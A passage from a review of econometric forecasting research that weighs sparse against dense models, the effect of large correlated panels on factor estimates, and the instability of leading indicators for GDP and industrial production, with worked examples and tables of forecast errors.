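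Selection works poorly when signals are weak, even if the true model is sparse. Suppose that 20 of 130 uncorrelated series matter, each with a coefficient of 0.1 noise standard deviations. Together they explain about 17 percent of the target's variance. With 220 observations, testing each series separately at the 5 percent level would select only five or six of the 20, along with five or six of the 110 irrelevant series.

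Shen and Xiu also returned to industrial production, with 119 predictors and data to the end of 2019. Compared with a constant forecast, ridge and the lasso both reduced the squared error by about 15 percent. Compared with an autoregressive benchmark, ridge reduced it by 3.5 percent and the lasso by 3.7 percent. So once the forecast included past growth, the other predictors improved it only slightly, and by about the same amount with either linear method. Random forests reduced the error more, by 9 percent.

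Researchers still disagree about which prior to use in vector autoregressions. Cross, Hou and Poon (2020), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with large Bayesian VARs*, found that three priors designed for sparse problems did not systematically improve on the usual ones. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, used 21 quarterly American series, including GDP, to forecast one quarter ahead from 1980 to early 2020. Like Fava and Lopes, they found that sparser priors gave sparser estimates. A dense prior did well until the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which the best sparse priors did better. The pattern was similar when they jointly scored only GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. Since no prior was best for every variable and period, they recommend averaging the forecasts and updating the weights as results come in.

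The target may also depend on both a common movement and a few details. Building permits, for instance, might matter partly because they follow the business cycle and partly because of something specific to housing. *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?* (2022) sets out a model that covers this case:

y = c₁F₁ + … + cᵣFᵣ + b₁u₁ + … + bₖuₖ + error.

Each F is a common factor, each u is the idiosyncratic component of one series, and most of the b coefficients are zero. If every b is zero, the model reduces to an ordinary factor regression.

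Beyhum and Striaukas (2023), in *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models*, test whether the factors capture all the predictive information. They remove the factors' influence from the target and every predictor, then check whether what remains of any predictor is more closely related to what remains of the target than chance would explain. They often found such a relationship in several macroeconomic and financial datasets. This is consistent with the case for density, because the sparse part is added to a dense one.

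Which details matter seems to vary by period. *Adaptive adequacy testing of high-dimensional factor-augmented regression model* (2025) used FRED-MD data to test whether factors alone were adequate. For 1992–2007, the tests rejected this for unfilled durable-goods orders and for the number of people unemployed for 5 to 14 weeks. For 2010–2020, they rejected it for consumer spending and for employment in trade, transport and utilities. But a statistically detectable relationship can still be too small to improve a forecast.

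*Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (Beyhum and Striaukas, 2023) addresses the question more directly for GDP, using weekly financial series and monthly economic ones to nowcast US growth. In stable periods, adding factors to a sparse regression did not significantly improve the nowcasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the model with both components beat the sparse regression and the factor regression used separately. This is consistent with a severe recession moving nearly every series at once, but the pandemic is a single, extreme episode.

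Giannone is still sceptical of sparsity. In 2025, he and Chi and colleagues chose a ridge-type penalty on the grounds that neither theory nor evidence strongly supports sparse forecasting models. The nowcasts by Beyhum and Striaukas are a reason to think this claim is too strong for GDP at short horizons.

### From industrial production to GDP

The best-known estimate in this dispute is for industrial production, and it could be too high or too low for GDP. GDP also includes services, construction and government, so more kinds of series could matter. But a GDP forecaster has only a third as many observations. By the formula in the first section, 30 freely estimated coefficients raise the expected squared error by about 5 percent with 659 observations and 16 percent with 220. Shrinkage reduces this increase, but weak signals are still harder to detect with fewer observations.

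Only one of Giannone and colleagues' applications had GDP as its target, and the results favoured a dense model. It covered the average growth of 90 countries between 1960 and 1985, with predictors such as institutions and geography. Factors that explain why one country grew faster than another over 25 years are of little use in forecasting the next quarter.

The direct evidence on quarterly US GDP is mixed. At short horizons, Mogliani and Simoni's sparse method narrowly beat factor models, while Goulet Coulombe and colleagues got better forecasts from factors than from the lasso. The two studies use different predictors, test periods and benchmarks, so their results are hard to compare.

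Whether a model is sparse also depends on what the forecaster counts. If GDP growth depends only on the first principal component of 130 series, the model has one predictor if we count the component and 130 if we count the series in it. The Leading Economic Index is likewise one predictor or ten. Giannone and colleagues counted the original series, because after seeing the data one can always construct some combination that makes a model look sparse. Their choice also matches how most people use the lasso. But it means that a dense result is not an argument against relying on one well-designed index.

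In three applications, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, found that arbitrary choices in coding the predictors, such as which category to treat as the baseline, moved sparse estimates by two standard errors or more. The same choices had no effect on least squares estimates. They studied regression estimates, not forecasts, but a forecaster who selects predictors from a panel makes similar choices, such as whether to enter two interest rates or one rate and the gap between them.

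Finally, a dense model can produce nearly the same forecasts as a sparse one. If growth depends only on total employment, and the panel also contains employment in each of twenty industries, an equation with all twenty industries, weighted by size, gives almost the same forecast as an equation with the total alone. In simulations with this kind of overlap, Giannone and colleagues found that their method could indicate a dense model when the true one was sparse. They doubt that this counts as a mistake, since the two models contain the same information. The difference still matters to a forecaster, because one series is much easier to follow than twenty.

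### Why uncertain names need not mean bad forecasts

A short list of series may forecast GDP well even if nobody can say which series belong on it. The choice of series can be uncertain either because no short list works or because many different ones do.

If a panel has 130 series that all measure the same common factor equally well, none of the roughly 270 trillion possible sets of ten is better than the others. A statistical method would therefore give every series the same low probability of belonging to the best ten. Yet if the series are like the clean ones in the previous section's table, the average of any ten captures most of the common factor.

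If the factor accounts for half the variance of GDP growth, and the forecaster knows how growth responds to it, using ten series instead of 130 raises the expected squared error by about 8 percent. That is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a list that one person can follow. A forecaster who picked the ten series by judgement would do as well as one who picked them by rule.

The small models that Giannone and colleagues tested lost accuracy, which is better evidence against short lists than uncertainty about which series belong on them. But a statistical procedure chose the predictors from 130 series and estimated a separate coefficient for each. They did not test a list chosen for broad coverage or a composite index with fixed weights. The result therefore counts most against using a rule to pick five or ten predictors and then relying on a single equation.

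A short list is harder to defend when the indicators are noisier. For the noisy series in the same table, using ten instead of 130 raises the expected squared error by about 38 percent. Which series belong on the list is just as uncertain as before, so a forecaster cannot use inclusion probabilities to determine which of the two situations applies.

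## Do extra series sharpen or blur a common factor?

In the calculations so far, the idiosyncratic components of different series were unrelated, so adding equally good series always improved the estimate of the common factor. But real panels contain employment in neighbouring industries, share indexes that cover many of the same companies, and several versions of the same orders data. These series share disturbances as well as the business cycle, so adding more of them can make the estimated factor worse.

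### A worked example

Suppose that a forecaster has four series, on factories, housing, consumers and finance. Each one equals the common factor plus a shock to its own category. The factor and the shocks all have a variance of 1, and the shocks are independent of one another. In the average of the four series, the variance of the error is

4 × (1/4)² = 0.25.

The forecaster then adds nine more factory series, all of which contain the same factory shock as the first. In a plain average of the 13 series, the factory shock has a weight of 10/13 and each of the other shocks a weight of 1/13. The error variance rises to

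(10² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 13² = 103/169 ≈ 0.61.

The error variance has more than doubled, although the new series are no noisier than the old ones. The factor's share of the average's variance has fallen from 80 to 62 percent. If the forecaster kept adding factory series, the error variance would approach 1, and the average would be no better than a single series.

Principal components do worse than the plain average here. The first component weights the series to maximize variance, so it favors the ten factory series, which move together. Each factory series gets about 1.8 times the weight of each other series, which raises the error variance to 0.74.

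The nine extra series raise the error variance only because they give the factory shock more weight. If the forecaster gave each category a quarter of the total weight, the variance would still be 0.25. It would also stay at 0.25 if every category had ten series instead of one, because the factory shock would again have a quarter of the weight. Ten times as much data would not improve the estimate. Boivin and Ng make the same point with the example of a researcher who accidentally enters every series twice.

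### What the theory assumes

The theory behind factor forecasts allows idiosyncratic components to be correlated, but only weakly. For each series, the absolute correlations between its idiosyncratic component and those of the other series must add up to less than some fixed limit, however many series the panel contains. A panel can meet this condition if it grows by adding new categories, but not if it keeps adding factory series, because each new one adds 1 to the sum for every other factory series. With one series from each of 40 independent categories, the error variance in the example would be 0.025.

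Since the condition is about panels that grow without limit, nobody can check whether a particular panel of 147 series meets it. Boivin and Ng instead measured the correlations that remained in the Stock and Watson panel after removing the common factors. For 115 of the 147 series, the idiosyncratic component had a correlation above 0.5 with that of some other series. The idiosyncratic components of two broad share-price indexes had a correlation of 0.99.

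The sum of absolute correlations averaged 14.6 per series, or about 0.1 for each pair. If all the correlations were positive, an average of 147 equally noisy series would contain as much noise as an average of about ten unrelated ones. This is a worst case, because some of the correlations are negative and offset the others.

The panel is also unbalanced. It has 25 series on employment and hours and 19 on output and income, but only five on consumption, although consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of American GDP. Economists call a category oversampled when it has more series than its importance for the forecast justifies.

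### Noisy series and crowded-out factors

Boivin and Ng describe two ways more data can hurt, one of which is that the added series are noisier than the existing ones or share their disturbances. People compiling a panel usually start with the best series in each category, so later additions tend to have both faults.

Noise alone is a less serious problem. The average of ten series with independent noise of variance 1 has an error variance of 0.10. Adding ten series with a noise variance of 4 raises it to 0.125. In general, doubling the number of series makes a plain average less accurate if the new series have more than three times the noise variance of the old ones. But principal components of standardised series give noisy series less weight. In this example they would lower the error variance to about 0.084, so using all twenty series would be better than using the original ten. The same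 method made the problem worse with the factory series.

In one set of simulations, Boivin and Ng tried 12,150 combinations of clean, noisy and correlated series. Correlated series made both the estimated factors and the forecasts worse. Noisy series helped at first and then hurt. In their fitted equation, the gain peaks at about 11 noisy series and disappears by about 22, though they never simulated more than 15.

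A large panel can also cause a forecaster to miss the factor that matters for the forecast. Suppose the economy has one factor for real activity and another for prices and interest rates, and the target depends only on the second. In a small set of price and interest-rate series, the price and interest-rate factor is the first principal component. If the forecaster adds many series on output and jobs, that factor becomes the second component, and a forecast that uses only the first component leaves it out.

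Boivin and Ng simulated this too. They scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is the best possible forecast and a score near 1 means the factors are almost no help. With 20 series driven by the right factor, the score was 0.28. After they added 20 series driven by the other factor, a forecast from one component scored 1.07 and a forecast from two components scored 0.30.

The same simulations also showed that a large panel may add little once the series are informative. Two components from those 40 series captured 94.4 percent of the variation in the two true factors, compared with 95.5 percent with 100 series.

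### Dropping series from the American panel

To see whether this matters in practice, Boivin and Ng used the 147 monthly series to forecast eight targets 12 months ahead, from 1971 to 1997. Four of the targets measured real activity and four measured prices, but none was GDP.

They screened the panel by the correlations between idiosyncratic components. For each series, they dropped the other series whose idiosyncratic component was most closely correlated with its own. When two series were each other's closest match, they kept the one that the common factors explained better. This left 71 series. Dropping the second-closest matches as well left 33. They also tried extracting factors only from the 46 series on prices, interest rates, exchange rates, money and credit.

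The table gives forecast errors relative to those of an autoregressive benchmark:

| Target | All 147 series | 33 series, screened on the full sample | 33 series, screened on past data only | 46 price and financial series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Personal income less transfers | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
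| Employment | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Consumer prices | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Consumer spending deflator | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| Consumer prices less food and energy | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Producer prices | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Boivin and Ng conclude that factors from as few as 40 series often do at least as well as factors from all 147. The second and fourth columns of figures support this for real activity. For prices, the 33 series tied with the full panel, and the 46 series rarely beat an autoregression.

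However, the screening behind the second column used the whole sample, including the years being forecast. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which idiosyncratic components would later be correlated. With screening on past data only, the 33 series still beat the full panel for income and employment but did worse than the panel for the other six targets, including industrial production. Averages over the four real targets were nearly equal, at 0.75 for the 33 series and 0.76 for the full panel.

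The result also depends on how many factors Boivin and Ng removed before measuring the correlations. When they removed three instead of their usual six, full-sample screening kept a different set of 33 series, and the relative error for industrial production was 0.92 instead of 0.62. Accuracy also did not improve steadily as they dropped more series. The intermediate set of 71 did worse than the full panel for all four real targets, with relative errors of 0.76 for industrial production and 1.01 for income. Dropping the series with the most correlated disturbances should have helped if those correlations were the only problem.

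The 46 price and financial series provide stronger evidence, because Boivin and Ng chose them by subject rather than by later correlations. The gain was largest for employment, where the relative error fell from 0.92 to 0.65. Crowding out is a plausible explanation, because the first component of the full panel mostly follows real activity, and the target's own past already contains much of that information. The 46 series also include several interest rate spreads, which may account for much of the improvement.

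A third group of 41 series shows the risk of choosing indicators by reputation. It contained housing starts, inventories, orders and share prices, many of them classic leading indicators. Factors from these series had relative errors between 0.96 and 1.06 for the four real targets, so they were practically useless at this horizon. They might have done better three or six months ahead, where most leading indicators are supposed to work.

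### One series from each category

Alvarez and colleagues tested a simpler way to avoid crowded categories by taking one series from each. They first simulated an economy with one common factor and ten categories. Each category has a headline series, equal to the factor plus a category shock. The large set has ten series per category, each equal to the headline series plus its own noise.

They then estimated the factor in three ways. One model used the ten headline series. Another used ten representative series, meaning the one in each category with the highest average correlation with the rest of its category. A forecaster can always find a representative series, but may not know which series is least noisy. The last model used all 100. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated factor in samples of 50 periods, when the category shocks are independent:

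| Setting | Ten headline series | Ten representative series | All 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor with little persistence, noise unrelated within categories | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Same factor, noise strongly correlated within categories | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Same, with one category oversampled | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Persistent factor, noise unrelated within categories | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
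| Persistent factor, correlated noise, one category oversampled | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In the oversampled cases, one category had 20 series and two others had five each. This imbalance alone raised the large model's error from 0.19 to 0.32 when noise within categories was correlated, much as in the factory example.

The headline series were almost certain to outperform the large set, because every other series was a noisier copy of one of them. Comparing the large set with the representative series is fairer, and in that comparison the large set did better as long as the factor had little persistence and no category was oversampled.

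The large model's poor results with a persistent factor are harder to attribute to the number of series. When noise is unrelated within categories, averaging the ten series in each category nearly reproduces the headline series, so an ideal method would have an error only slightly above 0.10. Alvarez and colleagues estimated the large model by a different, approximate method, which probably explains part of the gap. The short samples also matter. With a persistent factor and unrelated noise, the large model's squared forecast error was about 5 percent above that of the representative series in samples of 50 periods, but slightly below it in samples of 150.

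Blurring the factor also harms the forecast less than it harms the estimate of the factor. Between the most favourable setting and one of the worst, the large model's error in estimating the factor more than quadrupled, from 0.12 to 0.57. Its squared forecast error rose by only 36 percent, because most of that error came from noise in the target, which no estimate of the factor could have removed.

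The test on American data covered 1971 to 1998 and used the same panel as Boivin and Ng, minus one series. The 13 representative series were mostly headline totals, such as industrial production, total employment, housing starts, the S&P 500 and the gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the federal funds rate. The table gives typical errors (root mean squared) relative to those of an autoregression, with the number of factors chosen by a statistical criterion:

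| Target | 13 series, 1 month | 146 series, 1 month | 13 series, 6 months | 146 series, 6 months | 13 series, 12 months | 146 series, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Employment | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Producer prices | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

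For industrial production, the two sets were equally accurate at one and twelve months, but the small set's typical error was about 11 percent larger at six months. For employment, the large set was clearly more accurate at one month, and the small set was slightly more accurate at the longer horizons. The small set was more accurate in every comparison for prices, but only barely for consumer prices.

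The 2012 version of the study describes the small set's results as satisfactory or even better. In the published version, *Aggregate versus disaggregate information in dynamic factor models* (2016), Alvarez, Camacho and Perez-Quiros are more cautious and find no clear ranking on the American panel. They suggest that persistence in the targets may be the reason. If a target's own past already predicts it well, adding the factor or improving it helps the forecast less.

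A tie still favours the short list, because 13 series are much easier to maintain and explain than 146, but it does not show that the other 133 series are harmful.

### Evidence on GDP from Europe

The American comparisons leave out GDP, but some European ones include it. The sets of 14, 46 and 101 series mentioned in the first section come from Banbura and Modugno's (2014) work on nowcasting euro-area GDP, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Factor Models on Datasets with Arbitrary Pattern*. Alvarez and colleagues report that the small set gave better forecasts than the medium or large one, but they don't give the size of the gain.

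Caggiano, Kapetanios and Labhard (2009) took up Boivin and Ng's question, and reused their title, for the euro area, its six largest members and the United Kingdom. Alvarez and colleagues report that in some of these countries, factors from a screened set often did as well as factors from the full set, or better. They again give no error figures. They also cite Bańbura and Rünstler's work on euro-area GDP, where a large factor model put most of its weight on a fairly small number of indicators. This evidence is different because it concerns how a large model weights its series. Weaker series that receive little weight may add little to the model's forecasts, but they also do little harm.

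In 2020 the European Central Bank described its models for short-term forecasts of euro-area GDP, which date from a 2015 review and use a medium-sized set of about 30 monthly indicators. The bank may have chosen this size as much for ease of maintenance and communication as for accuracy, so the choice is weak evidence about which size forecasts best.

### How precisely a factor can be known

Comparing forecasts is an indirect way to judge a factor because the target adds a lot of noise. Poncela and Ruiz (2012), in *More is not always better*, examined how precisely the factor is estimated. They separated two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises because a forecaster cannot recover the factor perfectly from a limited number of noisy series, even knowing exactly how each series responds to it. Adding series reduces this uncertainty. The second arises because the forecaster has to estimate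 those responses from past data, and it shrinks with more years of data.

If the forecaster knew the responses and all the correlations, an extra series could never hurt. The forecaster would give it zero weight if it added nothing, and in the factory example would weight the four categories equally. The extra series do harm in that example because the forecaster doesn't know the correlations or uses a method that ignores them.

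An earlier table showed that ten clean series are nearly enough. For each additional series, the forecaster must estimate at least its response to the factor and the variance of its noise. A longer history would reduce the uncertainty about all these estimates, but adding series does not lengthen the history.

In a later paper, *Small versus big-data factor extraction in Dynamic Factor Models*, Poncela and Ruiz (2015) used a simulated economy and an American panel to compare factors from small and large sets of the same data. For a given method, the estimates were highly correlated, so the choice of set made little difference to the path of the factor. They were more worried about the margins of error, because the usual formula for principal components, which relies on large-panel theory, made them unrealistically narrow. A forecaster who takes those margins literally will greatly overestimate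 how precisely the large panel measures the state of the economy.

### Keeping every series and avoiding the harm

Defenders of large panels can accept all this and still argue that if some series get too much weight, the natural remedy is to change the weights rather than drop series.

The easiest remedy is to use more factors. In the factory example, the first two principal components contain all the information in two averages, one of the factory series and one of the other three series. Regressing GDP growth on both components can therefore weight the four categories equally again and bring the error variance back to 0.25. This requires estimating only one more coefficient.

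Alvarez and colleagues' results for the United States fit this explanation. When they allowed only one factor, the large set's typical error for industrial production 12 months ahead was 0.97 times the autoregression's, compared with 0.92 for the small set. When they chose the number of factors from the data, both ratios fell to 0.52. Much of the large set's apparent weakness came from the restriction to one factor.

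However, the extra coefficients can add substantially to forecast error when there are many categories and few observations. In simulations with strongly correlated noise within categories, the statistical criterion selected almost 11 factors on average, although the economy had only one. The extra factors brought the estimates closer to the truth but made the forecasts worse. With 50 periods of data and a factor with little persistence, the squared error was 1.52, compared with 1.34 when the model used one factor. By the formula in the first section, using one factor for each of 13 categories would raise the expected squared error by about 6 percent with 220 quarters of data and 36 percent with 50.

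Another remedy is to weight the series before extracting the factors. Boivin and Ng tried two versions, both of which kept all 147 series. One weighted each series in inverse proportion to the variance of its idiosyncratic component. The other gave less weight to series whose idiosyncratic components moved closely with those of many others. They also tried splitting the panel into three groups (real activity, prices and finance, and the 41 volatile series) and extracting one factor from each. The table uses the same targets and benchmark as before:

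| Target | Unweighted | Weighted by noise | Weighted by correlation | One factor per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Personal income less transfers | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Employment | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Average of the four price indexes | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

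These are the best results in favour of the defence. On average over the four real targets, all three methods beat both the unweighted panel and the 33 screened series. When Boivin and Ng extended the test to all 147 series as targets, weighting by correlation beat the unweighted panel for about 65 percent of them. But no method was best for every target. Weighting by noise reduced the error for employment by a third but made all four price forecasts worse.

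Weighting can fail because the forecaster has to estimate the weights. In the factory example, weighting by the true correlations would correctly give each factory series a tenth of the weight of each other series. But the forecaster doesn't know those correlations, and must first estimate a factor and then measure what it leaves unexplained. The first principal component in the example explains 99 percent of the variance of each factory series and only 32 percent of the variance of each other series. The factory series would therefore appear less noisy, and weighting by noise would give them even more weight than before.

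Boivin and Ng warn that extracting too few factors in the first step can distort the weights, so they normally extracted six. With only three factors, weighting by noise gave a relative error of 0.78 for employment instead of 0.62. The method still helped, but about half of the gain disappeared.

A more thorough approach is to model each series as the sum of a common factor, a category factor and its own noise. Suppose that every series in the factory example also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The average of the original four series then has an error variance of 0.50. Adding nine factory series to a plain average raises the error variance to 0.69. But if the forecaster first averages the ten factory series and then gives each category a quarter of the weight, the error variance falls to 0.44. The nine extra series now help because averaging reduces their individual noise without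 giving the factory shock more weight.

Alvarez and colleagues mention a model of this kind by Moench, Ng and Potter but leave a comparison with it to later research. Boivin and Ng's factors from three separate groups of series are a rough substitute. These factors improved the forecasts for all four real targets, but with only three groups, near-duplicate series within each group could still distort them.

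The most general solution would be to estimate the correlation between every pair of idiosyncratic components and weight the series accordingly. For the American panel of 147 series, that means estimating 10,731 correlations from 40 years of monthly data. Boivin and Ng point out that the standard calculation fails because it requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse once the factors have been removed.

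Practical methods therefore allow for some of these features and ignore others. In *A Two-Step Estimator for Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, Doz, Giannone and Reichlin first estimate the model from principal components, then re-estimate the factors with the Kalman smoother, which combines all the series over time. The second step accounts for persistence in the factors and for some series being noisier than others. They proved that the estimates become accurate as the panel grows. This result supports using the method when noise is unequal, but it doesn't show how well the method works when ten of the 13 series in a panel are factory series.

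Banbura and Modugno allowed each idiosyncratic component to depend on its own past. This helps when a disturbance such as a strike lasts several months, but it does not account for disturbances that several series share. Their nowcasts of euro-area GDP were still better with 14 series than with 101.

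## Do good leading indicators stay good?

Anyone who chooses indicators by their past record assumes the record will continue. Stock and Watson had reason to doubt this soon after they published their list of seven indicators in 1989. *Forecasting Output and Inflation* (Stock and Watson 2003) recounts that their recession index rose sharply when the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates narrowed in late 1988 and early 1989. No recession began until July 1990, and by then the index was giving little warning. An indicator can fail like this because its good record was partly luck, or because the economy has changed.

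### Luck in a good record

Suppose a forecaster tests 100 indicators over 60 quarters, and none of them is related to GDP growth or to the others. Most will have a correlation with growth of less than 0.15 in absolute value. But the strongest will typically have a correlation of about 0.35, so it will appear to explain 12 percent of the variance in growth. It won't help predict growth in new data, and relying on it will make the expected squared error about 12 percent higher than forecasting average growth every quarter would.

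A pool with no useful indicators is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the true correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, about the same as the chance error in measuring them over 60 quarters. Half of the variance in the measured correlations is then luck, so an indicator with a measured correlation of 0.4 has a true correlation of 0.2 on average. If growth and the indicator both have a variance of 1, a forecaster who gives the indicator a weight of b when its true correlation is r has an expected squared error of

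1 − 2br + b².

With b = 0.4 and r = 0.2, this is 1, so the indicator does not improve the forecast. With b = 0.2, it is 0.96. A useful indicator can therefore perform worse than expected even if nothing in the economy has changed, unless the forecaster shrinks its weight.

Actual indicators are correlated with each other, so testing 100 of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky result than in the example. But neighbouring quarters are also similar to each other, which makes chance correlations larger.

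### Hindsight in out-of-sample tests

An out-of-sample test exposes lucky indicators only if the researcher also chose the indicators without using data from the test period. In a fair test of the 100 useless indicators described earlier, the researcher picks the one with the strongest correlation with growth over the first 30 of the 60 quarters and uses it to forecast the last 30. Its correlation in the first half will be about 0.48, but its squared error in the second half will be about 23 percent higher than that of a forecast of average growth.

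Now suppose the researcher picks the indicator with the strongest correlation over all 60 quarters, estimates its weight on the first 30 and forecasts the rest. Although the weight comes only from past data, the indicator was chosen partly because it happened to do well in the second half. As a result, this useless indicator's squared error in those quarters will be about 7 percent lower than the average-growth forecast's.

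The effect appears in real data. When Boivin and Ng screened using only past data, their 33 series forecast industrial production less accurately.

Testing indicators that are already well known also introduces hindsight. Stock and Watson list five sets of researchers who, apparently independently, documented the link between the yield curve and output in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A test that starts in 1970 with the yield curve on its short list therefore relies on a discovery made almost twenty years later.

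Composite indexes have the same problem, because compilers usually recalculate an index's history when they change its components. In 2012 the Conference Board replaced the money supply with its new Leading Credit Index and applied the change back to 1990. The index's current values for 2008 therefore include a measure of credit conditions that forecasters did not have at the time.

This bias favours small sets. A panel of 130 series usually includes the famous indicators along with many forgotten ones, and each has little influence on the forecast. Knowing which series later became famous would change the panel's forecast only slightly, but it can determine every choice in a five-series list.

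### Asset prices in seven countries

Stock and Watson's 2003 study tested how well good records last. They collected up to 43 series for each of seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, for 1959–99. Most were asset prices in a broad sense, such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. They used each indicator, together with the target's own past, to forecast output and inflation, and compared its accuracy in 1971–84 and 1985–99. The table gives some of their MSFEs for American GDP growth four quarters ahead, relative to an autoregressive benchmark:

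| Indicator | 1971–84 | 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term minus overnight interest rate | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| Overnight interest rate | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| Growth of real share prices | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| Growth of the real money supply (M2) | 0.57 | 1.41 |
| Capacity utilisation | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Growth of the oil price | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| Average of all asset-price forecasts, without the extremes | 0.76 | 1.01 |

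The squared error of forecasts based on the interest rate gap went from about half the autoregression's to more than double. Part of this change came from the autoregression, whose typical error fell from 3.2 percentage points to 1.3 because American growth was much steadier after the mid-1980s. The typical error of the interest rate gap forecasts barely changed, from about 2.2 points in the first period to 2.1 in the second, even though growth had become easier to forecast.

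The other countries had similar reversals. Across 211 combinations of asset price, country and output measure, 31 percent beat the autoregression in the first period. About a third of those also beat it in the second, compared with just under a quarter of the rest. Success in the first period was therefore only weakly predictive of success in the second, and Stock and Watson treat the two as almost unrelated.

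They also checked whether luck alone could explain the reversals. They simulated thousands of artificial indicators whose relation with the target never changed, and measured how much each one's relative MSFE moved between the two periods. The middle half of the changes spanned 0.12 in the simulations but 0.34 in the real data, and the gap was wider still for more extreme changes. Many of the relations must therefore have shifted.

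Standard significance tests did not identify the reliable indicators. About 44 percent of the links with output were statistically significant over the full sample, but only 12 percent of the indicators beat the autoregression in both periods at a horizon of two quarters. A link that was strong for twenty years and then disappeared can still be statistically significant over the full forty years.

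Economic theory gives reasons to expect such shifts. The usual explanation for why the interest rate gap predicts output is that tighter monetary policy raises short-term rates and then slows the economy. On this account, how well the gap predicts output depends on how the central bank behaves and on what causes recessions. Stock and Watson point out that explaining why an indicator failed is much easier than knowing in advance which one will work next.

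### Sixty indicators for American GDP

Banerjee, Marcellino and Masten (2003), in *Are there any reliable leading indicators for U.S. Inflation and GDP Growth?*, used a broader pool of 60 indicators, including production, sales, interest rates, money and trade. Some appeared both as levels and as growth rates. The data began in 1975. At the end of each year from 1984 to 1999, they forecast GDP growth over the next eight quarters and calculated the typical error over those quarters. This gives a separate score for each date, which reveals indicators that work only in some years, even if their average score is good.

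Most of the tests used the indicators' actual future values, which gave the indicators an unrealistic advantage. Even so, the autoregression beat more than half of them at all 16 dates. Only three of the 60 indicators beat it at least half the time: growth in the production of non-durable consumer goods, in construction output and in exports.

The best indicator always beat the autoregression, but which indicator was best changed from date to date. Twelve different indicators came first at the 16 dates, none more than twice. Growth in the M1 money supply was the best indicator at the end of 1988 and 1989 and the worst at the end of 1995. The cost of residential construction was best in 1985 and 1986 and worst in 1999. The long-term government bond yield was best in 1994 and worst in 1998.

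They also tried three ways of using many indicators at once: automated general-to-specific selection from a group of series, selection from six common factors, and pooling. The table shows how often each method at least matched the autoregression over eight quarters:

| Method | Dates on which it matched or beat the autoregression |
|---|---|
| Best single indicator, with hindsight | 16 of 16 |
| Automated selection from eight indicators with good records, with hindsight | 6 of 9 |
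| Automated selection from six factors | 5 of 9 |
| Automated selection from production growth series and the unemployment rate | 1 of 10 |
| Median of all the single-indicator forecasts | 5 of 16 |
| Single indicator with the best recent record | 8 of 10 |

A forecaster at the time could not have used the first two methods. Among the others, factors did better than pooling or a list built from one economic category. When automated selection used a looser significance threshold, one of the selected models had a typical error of more than 1,300 percentage points at the last date.

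Only the last row tests what a forecaster could have done. At each date, Banerjee and colleagues chose the indicator with the lowest error over the latest eight quarters and forecast its future values instead of using the actual ones. Over four quarters, this method beat the autoregression at 10 of 11 dates. They consider the result encouraging, and it is the best evidence here that a forecaster can adapt when the most useful indicator changes.

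However, the individual errors look odd. At seven of the ten dates, the feasible choice had a lower eight-quarter error than the best indicator chosen with hindsight. For forecasts made at the end of 1991, the errors were 0.56 and 1.77 points respectively. This could happen because the two tests treat the indicators' future values differently. But it would be surprising for less information to help so much and so often, so a forecaster should not count on an 80 percent success rate.

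### Selection and pooling in Germany

Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher (2009), in *Pooling versus model selection for nowcasting with many predictors*, compared selecting models for German GDP in hindsight with selecting them using only information available at the time. They used 111 monthly indicators and tested their forecasts on the 32 quarters from 2000 to 2007. They built two models for each indicator, one with past GDP growth and one without, for a total of 222. They also built 168 factor models, which differed in the number of factors and the estimation method. The benchmark was average GDP growth over the estimation sample.

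Good models were easy to find with hindsight, but a forecaster in 2000 did not know which ones they would be. Of the 222 single-indicator models, 20 (9 percent) beat the benchmark in all three monthly rounds of nowcasts, and many of those 20 used surveys of business expectations. Only five of the factor models beat it in all three rounds.

Kuzin and colleagues then chose models as a forecaster would have had to, either by a statistical criterion or by accuracy over the previous four quarters. Most of the advantage disappeared, although choosing among factor models by their recent accuracy still worked fairly well.

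Pooling forecasts worked better than selecting a single model. Depending on the horizon, the pooled forecast was more accurate than 93 to 100 percent of the single-indicator models and 86 to 100 percent of the factor models. Some individual models were more accurate still, but a forecaster would have had to identify them in advance. Pooling the factor models also seemed to work better than pooling the single-indicator models, so combining the series before averaging the forecasts had some benefit.

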